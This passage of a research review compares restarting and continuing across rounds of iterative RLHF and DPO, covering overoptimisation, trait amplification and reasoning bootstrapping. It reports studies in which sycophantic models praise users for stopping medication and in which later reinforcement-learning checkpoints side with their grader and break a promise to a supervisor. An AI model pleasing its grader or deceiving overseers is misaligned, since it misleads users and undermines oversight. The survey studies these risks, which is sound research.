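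| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with a moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

More than half of the improvement over an ordinary run had come by the end of round 1, which starts from the SFT model as an ordinary run does. The interpolated starts can explain only the later improvement, which stopped after round 3. Training two policies per round took a total of 46,000 steps by the end of round 3, compared with 9,000 for an ordinary run. Ramé and colleagues didn't test whether simply continuing an ordinary run for as long would have done as well.

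In rounds 4 and 5, the reward kept rising while the side-by-side results stayed flat, which looks like mild overoptimisation. The researchers couldn't check this with a gold model because they were already training against their largest reward model. Answer length is another sign of it, since reward models often prefer long answers and the third round's policy wrote longer ones than the first round's at the same KL. Training one of the two merged policies with a small length penalty reduced the problem, and the merged result had a better trade-off between reward and KL than before.

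Wolf and colleagues used only the last of WARP's three steps, so their experiment isn't really a test of WARP. Ramé and colleagues had found that interpolating back from a single policy gains much less reward than interpolating back from a merged pair. Wolf and colleagues might have closed more of the gap to restarting if they had merged two policies in each round.

A model made by averaging weights can also be used only as the reference model. Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, did this with three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and got better results than with ordinary PPO. They attribute the improvement to the policy being able to move further from its reference without becoming unstable. So when an averaged model helps, the benefit may come from using it as the reference model rather than as the starting point.

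### Later work on the same loop

Nobody appears to have repeated Wolf and colleagues' comparison of starting points using larger models or human judges, though some later papers are relevant to parts of it.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model. The reward model learns partly from pairs of answers, one from before a policy update and one from after, which keeps it up to date with the policy. Each new round restarts both models from their base versions and uses the trained ones only to produce better data. Both models improved in the second round. This is another case of restarts working well, but there was no comparison run that continued from the trained models, so we can't tell whether the restarts caused the improvement.

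Wolf and colleagues note that the ideal end point of repeated retraining would be a reward model that stays the same when retrained on the answers of a policy optimised against it. Retraining is guaranteed to reach such a point only under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model leads to only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO doesn't generally satisfy this condition, because a slight change in the scores can produce a quite different policy.

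Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic. In their analysis, changing the policy alters both its current score and the data used to train the next reward model. Ordinary iterated RLHF accounts for only the first effect. They show that the policy can then settle on poor answers that the reward model overrates, and that feedback on those answers can reinforce the reward model's mistake. To prevent this, they add a term to policy training that accounts for the effect on the next reward model. The added term prevented the collapse in simple simulated environments and in a pipeline with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

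This seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' finding that the reward model gets more accurate from round to round. Both findings could hold if the outcome depends on what the new comparisons contain. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every old batch, so the reward model was always trained partly on answers without the policy's latest faults. Restarting doesn't remove the feedback that Gauthier and colleagues describe, since the old policy still generates the answers for the next batch.

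*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) comes closest to a newer test of the starting point itself. It runs repeated cycles of DPO both from the previous model and from the initial one, but it measures whether a model's traits grow stronger, not whether the model overoptimises a reward.

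## Iterative direct preference optimisation in open research

University groups can rarely afford crowdworkers or long PPO runs, which keep four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a network that predicts future reward. Much of the open research on repeated rounds therefore uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Meta chose for Llama 3. In DPO, the reference model limits how far the policy changes and is also the baseline for measuring what the policy has learned so far.

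### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, began with the formula for the ideal policy, π*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

Any policy therefore implies a reward. It scores an answer highly if it makes that answer much likelier than the reference model does. The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the term cancels. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is

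−log σ( β log(π(A)/p₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/p₀(B)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with the policy's implied reward in place of a separate model's score. With perfect optimisation, DPO would reach the same policy as training a reward model on the comparisons and then running penalised reinforcement learning against it.

When the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that A wins is 50%. With β at 0.1, raising that chance to 88% requires making A about 500 million times more likely relative to B than it is under the reference. In a 200-token answer, raising the probability of each token by only about 10% would achieve this.

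The loss gives more weight to pairs the policy hasn't yet learned. A pair with an implied preference probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.5, while one at 99.3% gets only 0.007. If the developer then makes the latest policy the new reference, every pair returns to 50% and a weight of 0.5. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) resets the reference after each stage of increasingly hard comparisons partly for this reason, arguing that a distant reference can cause large penalties or vanishing gradients. But a reset also restores the weight on any wrong preference that reappears in the data.

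### The RLHF Workflow recipe

A single DPO run trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that other models wrote. In iterative DPO, the current policy answers a new set of prompts, a reward model or language model judges the answers, and DPO runs again on the resulting pairs. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe, with data and code, in *RLHF Workflow*.

The SFT model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fine-tuned on public instruction data. A reward model trained on a mixture of public preference datasets judged answers in place of people in every round. The rounds therefore added new answers but no new human judgements, unlike Anthropic's.

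Training ran for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each. The policy generated several answers to each prompt (the paper gives 8 in one place and 16 in another), half of them at a higher sampling temperature. The answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. This is the recipe's exploration step, since two answers drawn at random are often too similar for the policy to learn much from them. DPO made two passes over the data, with β set to 0.1.

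| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6% |
| Offline DPO | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1% |

All three are automated tests of chat ability. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's own, with a correction for length. Meta's chat version of the same base model scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2. On tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding, the iterative model scored about the same as the SFT model or better.

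The gain depended heavily on the reward model. When Dong and colleagues switched to UltraRM-13B, which is more biased toward long answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 20.7%, below offline DPO. Subtracting a length penalty from their own reward model's scores raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 22.1%. Members of the same group later ran iterative DPO on mathematics problems, using rules instead of a learned reward model to check the answers (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025).

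### Where each round started

Dong and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy but kept the SFT model as the reference throughout. The training command in their code, *Online RLHF*, has separate settings for the two. They contrast continuing from the previous policy with restarting, which they attribute to Bai and colleagues and to their own group's 2023 work. Continuing halved their training time, and they report that they "do not see performance regression with this choice", but they give no scores for a restarted version.

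The size of the saving suggests that Dong and colleagues trained the continued policy only on the newest batch in each round. Over three rounds, that policy would train on three batches. A restarted policy has to relearn everything, so it trains on one batch, then two, then three, for a total of six. The published algorithm uses all earlier batches in every round, but they also describe the two schemes as using the same data in a different order, which better fits training only on the newest batch.

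Continuing from the previous round's model did no visible harm here, though it failed badly in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. The reward model was over a hundred times larger than their 70-million-parameter one, and each round was a short DPO run rather than thousands of steps of PPO. The fixed reference probably helped too, because it lets a continued policy keep its implied reward from earlier rounds, so pairs it already ranks correctly barely change it. Still, three rounds with no restarted run for comparison are weak evidence that continuing is safe.

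### Why a fixed dataset may not be enough

The theory behind the recipe comes from the 2023 paper by Xiong and colleagues, which treats RLHF as a contextual bandit. In this kind of problem, a learner sees a prompt and gives an answer that earns a reward but doesn't affect later prompts. Here the learner never sees the reward, only comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It tries to maximise the true reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Earlier theory mostly left out this penalty, and without it the ideal policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time.

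Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as politeness and accuracy. A comparison gives information about a feature's weight only if its two answers differ in that feature. Suppose also that we have 100 comparisons whose answers differ by one unit of politeness and never in accuracy. On the paper's measure, with its smoothing constant set to 1, the uncertainty about a one-unit difference is then about 0.1 for politeness and 1 for accuracy. A thousand more such comparisons would leave the uncertainty for accuracy at 1, while ten whose answers differ by one unit of accuracy instead would reduce it to 0.3.

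A fixed dataset is likely to have such gaps where they matter most. In Anthropic's runs, the KL divergence from the initial model passed 25, so the initial model would almost never have written the trained policy's answers, which were typically e^25, or about 72 billion, times less likely under it. Data from another model may not help either. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma chat model.

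If no new data are available, the cautious approach is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. The resulting policy is assured of doing well only in comparison with alternatives that the data cover. Batch exploration instead collects new comparisons each round, using two policies. One is the best policy given all the data so far. The other, which Xiong and colleagues call the enhancer, differs from the first where the reward is most uncertain, without moving too far from it. Comparing their answers fills the gaps in the data that matter for the current policy.

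The main guarantee is that, with large enough batches, at least one round's policy will very probably come within a chosen tolerance of the best possible value of the penalised objective. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to d, and the total number of comparisons with d² divided by the square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many comparisons. The method doesn't need a good initial dataset.

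The theory makes the strong assumptions that the true reward is a bounded, weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and that each round finds its ideal policy exactly. It also requires the learner to calculate the uncertainty, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. In practice, researchers replace the enhancer with best-of-several sampling. Picking the best of eight answers moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most 1.2, so it stays close to the current policy. With 100 features, the formula for the number of rounds gives about 650, while the experiments used three. The theory is therefore better as an argument for exploring than as a guide to how many rounds to run.

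It also gives no reason to prefer restarting or continuing, since it assumes that every round reaches its ideal policy.

Ye and colleagues extend the approach to preferences that no reward can describe. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Their method treats training as a game between two models and searches for a policy that no other policy beats. They prove a similar guarantee, now assuming a finite set of candidate preference models that includes the true one. When the KL penalty is negligible, the policy's win rate against any other policy is at least 50% minus the tolerance.

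In one set of experiments, each of the three rounds began by retraining the preference model on all the comparisons so far, then restarted training from the SFT model. The resulting model scored 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for the same kind of training on a fixed dataset.

### Different choices in different papers

Yuan and colleagues used no outside judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their model wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them itself, following written instructions. They then trained it on the resulting pairs with DPO. Continuing from the previous round's model has an added benefit here, because the policy is also the judge and may get better at judging. Restarting from the initial model would lose any improvement in judging unless the previous round's model were kept as the judge.

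*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes a related method that scores new answers with the previous round's implicit reward, adjusted for length. Scoring requires both that round's policy and its reference model. The method worked better than asking the model to grade answers.

More recently, *SAEExplainer* (2026) used two rounds of DPO to train a model to describe what features inside a language model respond to.

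| Work | Starting checkpoint | Reference model | Comparisons used in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, 2023 | SFT model | SFT model | All so far |
| Dong and colleagues | Previous policy | SFT model | All so far, or possibly only the newest |
| Ye and colleagues | SFT model | SFT model | All so far |
| Yuan and colleagues | Previous policy | Presumably the previous policy | Newest |
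| *SAEExplainer* | Apparently the previous policy | Previous policy | Newest |

None of these papers compares its starting checkpoint with the alternative while keeping everything else equal. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* runs both versions in its study of traits, but its reference model is always the model that the round starts from, so the starting checkpoint and the reference model change together.

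### Merging past policies into the reference

When the reference is always the previous policy, mistakes in one round's labels affect the starting point for measuring the next round's progress. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, a paper from May, propose using a blend of the policies so far. After each round, they freeze those policies and learn how much weight to give each one, choosing the weights so that the merged model favours preferred answers over rejected ones. An extra term stops all the weight from going to a single policy. The merged model becomes the next round's reference. (WARP merges weights too, but to produce the policy that the next round starts from.)

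Experiments tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds. In each round, UltraRM-13B labelled the answers, and a random fraction of the labels were then swapped. GPT-4.1-nano judged how often each policy's answers beat the SFT model's.

| Swapped labels | Reference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Previous policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| None | Learned merge | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
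| 10% | Previous policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | Learned merge | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Previous policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | Learned merge | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO kept improving, but with 10% or 30% of the labels swapped, it got worse in the third round. The merged reference prevented that decline and also helped with clean labels. A simple average of the policies reached 63.7% in the third round with 10% of labels swapped, so learning the weights accounts for more than half of the gain over the ordinary method. A version of DPO with a loss designed for noisy labels reached 65.9% without merging.

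The experiment omits the most useful comparison, a reference fixed at the SFT model. The merge appears to include the SFT model, so merging may help mainly by pulling the reference back towards that model. If so, keeping the SFT model as the reference, as Dong and colleagues did, might work as well and would be simpler. Fu and Xue also don't state which checkpoint each round's policy starts from, and they tested only one small model.

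### How much of the gain comes from new answers?

By 2024, several groups had found that training on fresh answers beat training on a fixed dataset. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated why in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data fully explained the gap, and that it persisted with larger policies. Policies trained offline became good at telling which of two answers was better, but were worse at writing good ones.

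In their 2023 experiments, Xiong and colleagues gave offline and iterative DPO the same number of labels. Offline DPO used about 77,000 comparisons. The iterative version began with 25,000 of them and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, labelled by a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. Offline DPO had a gold score of 2.15, and the iterative version 2.67. GPT-4 preferred the iterative model on 42 of 100 prompts and the offline one on 13, with 45 ties.

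But they also tried a method that used no new labels from the gold model. It trained an ordinary reward model on the original comparisons and used that model to choose among new answers over several steps. The method scored 2.59, which is about 85% of the improvement.

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset can't contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does. In many published comparisons of iterative and offline DPO, the reward model has also learned from extra datasets, so an advantage for iteration is unsurprising. But in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found that iterative DPO still won when they trained the reward model on exactly the same preference data as offline DPO.

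Their explanation is that a separate reward model learns preferences better than a policy does. It reduces each answer to one number, whereas DPO's implied reward adds up probabilities over every token and has far more freedom to fit noise. When they flipped labels at random, the implied reward could memorise the flips, but the separate reward model couldn't. With real labels, the separate model also estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

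This suggested DP3O, a less compute-intensive method in which the policy generates no new answers. DP3O trains a separate reward model on the fixed comparisons, then uses it to replace each all-or-nothing label with a probability. If people preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, averaging that with the original 100% label gives a target of 80%. Training then stops pushing the two answers apart once the policy's implied probability for A reaches 80%, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing it towards 100%.

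The main test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 4,700 training prompts. Each win rate below is the average of two comparisons, one against the SFT model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
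| Iterative DPO, 3 rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but with clean labels DP3O closed only about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in its third round. Its first round, which used a third of the prompts, reached just 41.2%, and its second was still slightly behind offline DPO. With 45% of labels flipped, the reward model was so unreliable that iterative DPO made the policy worse each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. DP3O did better because it uses the reward model's probabilities, which are near 50% when the model is uncertain, whereas iterative DPO turns every judgement into a definite label.

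On AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 17.6% with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 19.3% with DP3O and 18.2% with DPO. On the Mistral model, DP3O did about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the time. Both models were worse at grade-school mathematics than before preference training, though their average over six general benchmarks rose.

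In these experiments, each round generated new answers for a judge whose training had ended before the first round. DP3O can replace part of that work, but not rounds like Anthropic's, in which people judge answers that no earlier model would have written, because those judgements add information that the original dataset doesn't contain.

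## What happens to a model's traits over repeated rounds

Most experiments on repeated rounds measure answer quality, but training also changes a model's manner and opinions. A chat benchmark may miss such a change or even score it as an improvement. If a slightly sycophantic assistant's answers are used to train the next one, the sycophancy could grow, hold steady or fade. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests this with series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. It finds that repeating the training mostly changes nothing further, which is what "idempotent" means. The main exception is DPO when each round continues from the previous model.

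### Seven implanted traits

The researchers, at the University of Chicago, first gave each model a trait by training it on a small set of examples written by language models. Three of the traits relate directly to safety: sycophancy, misanthropy, and "misalignment", which here means risky financial advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up. The others are hopelessness, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, a superstitious optimism called "lucky", and a mystical, effusive tone called "bliss". In one training example for bliss, the assistant tells a user who feels invisible that "the Spiral sees all".

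In each later cycle, the latest model wrote new text and the next model trained on it. The researchers tried supervised training on chat answers to everyday requests for advice, supervised training on free-form documents (to simulate AI-written text getting into pretraining data), and DPO.

The researchers measured a trait by asking the model 12 questions that allowed the trait to appear without asking for it. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 100, both for the trait and for coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the model's trait score at cycle four or later was at least 15 points above that of the model they had first given the trait. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's ratings, but a single high score in any of those cycles is enough to meet the threshold.

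### Copying mostly preserves or loses a trait

In the main supervised experiments, every cycle started from the initial model, so a trait could pass from one model to the next only through the training text. How well it survived depended largely on the amount of that text. When each model trained on 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and in one set of runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. With only a few dozen answers, traits were more likely to fade.

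A few of the small runs did amplify a trait, but a small change in the setup could reverse the result. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned the lucky trait from 24 examples and each model passed on 30 or 40 answers, the trait grew stronger over the cycles. With 26 examples at the start, it fell to near zero by cycle six.

The researchers then repeated the amplifying runs with new random seeds. When they kept the model that first had the trait, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait, and 20 of those came from a single set of 30 repeats for hopelessness. When they also retrained that first model, only 1 of 170 did. This was partly because the first step was so sensitive to the number of examples. For hopelessness, 14 examples raised the score above 5%, 16 raised it above 40%, and 18 above 80%, so a retrained model often ended up with almost none of the trait.

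Document training gave similar results. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait, and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

Amplified models also tended to break down. A model with an amplified "lucky" trait wrote strings of clover and sparkle emojis, and one with an amplified "hopeless" trait repeated "I'm sorry". The researchers regard this breakdown as a natural deterrent, since no company would release such a model. This is less reassuring for sycophancy, because the amplified sycophantic models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

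### Growth under continued DPO

For DPO, the researchers used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and four of the traits: lucky, bliss, misanthropy and misalignment. The first cycle used 100 pairs, with an example of the trait as the preferred answer and the initial model's answer as the rejected one. From then on, the newest model wrote all the preferred answers and the initial model wrote all the rejected ones. Each cycle used 40 to 160 pairs and started from the newest model.

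The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly across many settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became much shorter. Three of the lucky runs, all with many pairs and a low β, became incoherent. In the others, the model's choice of words became more varied as the trait grew, so it wasn't just repeating a few stock phrases.

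The researchers report that the growth disappeared for lucky and misanthropy when they restarted every cycle from the initial model. Amplification appeared in only one configuration, with 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

| Training | Restart each cycle | Continue from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chat answers | Mostly held or faded | About the same (hopelessness only) |
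| Supervised, on documents | Amplified in 12 of 270 runs | No amplification (one model) |
| DPO | None, with one short-lived exception | Reliable growth in lucky and bliss, less in the other two |

The right-hand column rules out the simplest explanation, that keeping the weights from one cycle to the next is enough to make a trait grow. Training a model to imitate its own answers does little to move it beyond them, whichever checkpoint it starts from.

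### Where the growth comes from

Unlike imitation, DPO trains a model away from some answers as well as towards others. Here, the newest model's answers were always labelled as preferred and the first model's as rejected, to represent users who consistently prefer the latest version. No person or judge compared the answers.

These labels amount to a reward. Take two answers, A and B, one from the newest model and one from the initial model. If A is much likelier under the newest model than under the initial one, and B isn't, then A is probably the preferred answer. The odds follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with log(p_new/p₀) as the score, where p_new is the newest model and p₀ the initial one. With unlimited pairs and training carried to completion, the next model would be proportional to

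p_ref · (p_new/p₀)^(1/β)

In these experiments, the reference model p_ref was always the model that the cycle started from, which was p_new under continuation and p₀ under restarts.

Suppose the initial model gives a lucky answer 20% of the time, the newest model 30%, and β is 0.4, the highest value the researchers used. Under continuation, the formula gives 62% after one more round and 99.5% after two. Under restarts, it gives 49% after one round and 88% after two. So with full training, the trait should grow under restarts too, but more slowly.

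The trait didn't grow under restarts in the experiments, probably because each cycle was so short. One pass through 40 to 160 pairs, two at a time, makes only 20 to 80 updates to the weights, which move the model a small distance toward the trait. Continuation adds these distances together, while a restart discards each one. The exception fits this explanation, since its 600 pairs and constant learning rate let a single cycle move the model further. Restarts may therefore not prevent growth when each round is long, as it usually is in commercial training.

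The experiment also can't separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from that of the reference model, and updating the reference each round is enough to let the effects of successive rounds accumulate. To separate them, it would need to continue from the newest model while keeping the initial model as the reference, as Dong and colleagues did in their recipe. Under the formula, full training would then give the same result as with restarts. In short cycles the trait would probably still build up, but more slowly as the model moved away from its reference.

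When the researchers took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of the initial one, the lucky trait still grew reliably. The rejected answers therefore don't need to come from the same model every round, as long as the preferred answers show slightly more of the trait than the rejected ones.

In an ordinary round, the labels don't favor a trait by design, as they did in the experiment. People usually compare answers from the same model or from several recent ones, and a trait grows only if they tend to pick the answer that shows more of it. That is plausible for sycophancy, as the GPT-4o update suggests. But people may also stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme, and training on their labels would then start to weaken it. The experiment shows how far a constant preference can change a model, but it didn't test how constant people's preferences are.

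### How far to follow the advice

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* recommends limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another and measuring traits that users are likely to reward, such as exaggerated positivity. It also suggests future work on mixing supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset into the DPO cycles.

In their LessWrong summary of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, the researchers call restarting the cleanest defence they have evidence for, but "likely unrealistic" because it would stop developers from making cumulative improvements. This seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Llama 3 were both restarted every round, and the data preserved their improvements. But data can also preserve traits, as the runs with bliss showed.

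The evidence for a particular limit on DPO cycles is thin because it comes from one small model, and the paper gives no safe number of cycles. The examples that introduced the traits were extreme, and the researchers say they chose them because more realistic set-ups produced no amplification. Sycophancy, the trait that matters most for assistants, isn't among the four in the paper's DPO results, although the summary lists it among those that grew. Measuring traits after every round is sound advice whichever checkpoint a developer starts from, and it takes far fewer resources than restarting.

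### Tendencies the first model already has

All seven traits were implanted, and some were almost absent from the initial models, which scored between 2 and 5 for hopelessness. A tendency that a model already has might behave differently. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) borrows a theory from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

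In this theory, called iterated learning, every learner begins with the same prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about which patterns are likely. It sees examples produced by the previous learner, settles on the pattern that best combines its prior with the examples, and produces examples for the next one. A filter may remove patterns that fail at some task. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations the learners settle on a pattern that the prior favours, among those that pass the filter. (Strictly, it may be a local peak of the prior instead of the highest one.)

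Each learner in this theory starts from the same prior, so the theory describes training that restarts from the same model each round. It predicts that a bias can still grow over generations if the initial model already leans towards it. An implanted trait that the initial model disfavours should tend to fade, and many did in the supervised experiments.

The amount of data also affects whether a trait survives. Suppose the prior favours a plain style over an effusive one by 9 to 1, and that a plain writer gives an effusive answer 40% of the time and an effusive writer 60%. If a learner sees five answers, three of them effusive, the evidence favours the effusive style by only 1.5 to 1, which is too little to outweigh the prior. If it sees 50 answers, 30 of them effusive, the evidence favours that style by about 58 to 1, and the style survives. This would explain why bliss lasted when each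 model passed on hundreds of answers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which tests the theory by fine-tuning models on natural language, also predicts that a large sample (50,000 passages in its case) will slow the growth of biases without stopping it.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory mainly by putting one generation's examples in the next generation's prompt, without changing any weights. In one task, models invented acronyms, for which they tend to prefer common words. In one case, only 4 of the 20 starting examples spelled common words, but about 94% did after repeated generations. When the researchers passed on only examples that spelled uncommon words, the share of common words stayed between 22% and 50%, depending on the starting mixture.

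They also ran DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with another language model ranking its answers for helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer and ended up much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful, but too strong a preference for brevity made them much less helpful. This model carried its weights over from round to round, unlike the learners in the theory, so the experiment provides little evidence about restarts. But it suggests that changing what the judge rewards can restrain a known bias without a restart.

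### Traits that grow during a single run

A trait can also grow when the reward has nothing to do with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a characteristic spreads through a population. If answers with a trait make up a share p of a model's output, and an update makes them w times as likely on average, the share changes by

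p · (w − 1)

If a trait appears in 10% of a model's answers (p) and an update multiplies that share by 1.5 (w), the share rises by 5 percentage points. If p is 1%, the same update adds only half a point. The trait doesn't need to be part of the reward, because w exceeds 1 whenever training favours answers that happen to have it.

Soubki and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt contained a user's hint. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, hints had almost no effect on its answers by the end. A random guess among the four options is right 25% of the time, so following the hints earned more reward than guessing only when they were more accurate than that. With the more accurate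 hints, the model became deferential within 100 updates, although the reward was perfectly accurate.

A restart would return p to its original value, which would delay the trait's growth. The trait would still be connected to the reward, so it would start to grow again in the next round. A continued policy starts that round with the share it had at the end of the previous one.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far each of four checkpoints acted on what it believed its grader rewarded. The grader is the automated process that scores answers during training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

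A model that follows its users' preferences and one that follows its grader's behave alike whenever those preferences match, so ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preferences the model follows.

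On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the difference changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear in some tests and mixed in others.

A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its task. The latest checkpoint broke this promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task finished. The earliest checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions.

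Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of growth comes from one run of one model family. The run had no rounds of preference comparisons, and there was no restarted run to compare it with. The result still suggests that more reinforcement learning on the same weights can strengthen a tendency to please the grader, which is a reason to be cautious about continuing from them across many rounds. But one long round after a restart might have the same effect, so the amount of training since the last restart may matter more than the number of rounds.

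Restarting would discard this tendency along with the weights, unless the model learned it again from the new round's data. Developers might find it hard to filter out of that data because, unlike emojis and apologies, it isn't visible in an answer. An honest answer looks the same whether the model wanted to be honest or expected its grader to reward honesty.

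## Returning to the base model with a stronger model's outputs

A restart discards what the last model learned, both good and bad. To keep more of the good, a developer can train a strong model, have it answer many prompts, select the best answers and train the base model on them. Meta relied on this method in its restarts for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and it has become common in training models to reason. In most of the cases below, developers rewarded correct answers rather than answers people prefer. These cases are still relevant because the developers also had to choose which model to start from, and one team tested that choice. A check for correctness is harder to exploit than a reward model, so these cases are better evidence about forgetting than about overoptimisation.

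### STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before answering. They had thousands of questions with answers but only about ten examples of written reasoning. They put those examples in the prompt, had the model reason through each question, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and left the hint out of the training example. They fine-tuned GPT-J on all the reasoning they kept, then used the new model to write the next set. The loop was inspired by expert iteration, a method from game-playing AI in which an apprentice learns to imitate a slower expert.

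STaR restarted training from the original GPT-J in each iteration. The only reason it gives is "to avoid overfitting", and it doesn't report results for a version that continued from the previous iteration's model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly and 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On grade-school mathematics, STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers.

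Starting over from the base model took a lot of training. The first iteration took 40 steps and each later one took 20% more, so the 30th took 7,912, at which point the researchers capped the number. By then training had used about 47,000 steps, most of them on models whose weights the researchers discarded.

Restarting also didn't stop the model's style from drifting. When the researchers left the original examples out of later prompts, the model's reasoning looked less and less like those examples, even though every iteration began from the same GPT-J. The drift must have passed through the training text, as emojis did at Meta. Bad reasoning can pass the same way, because the filter checks only the answer, and a guess among five options is right 20% of the time.

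### A direct test on programming problems

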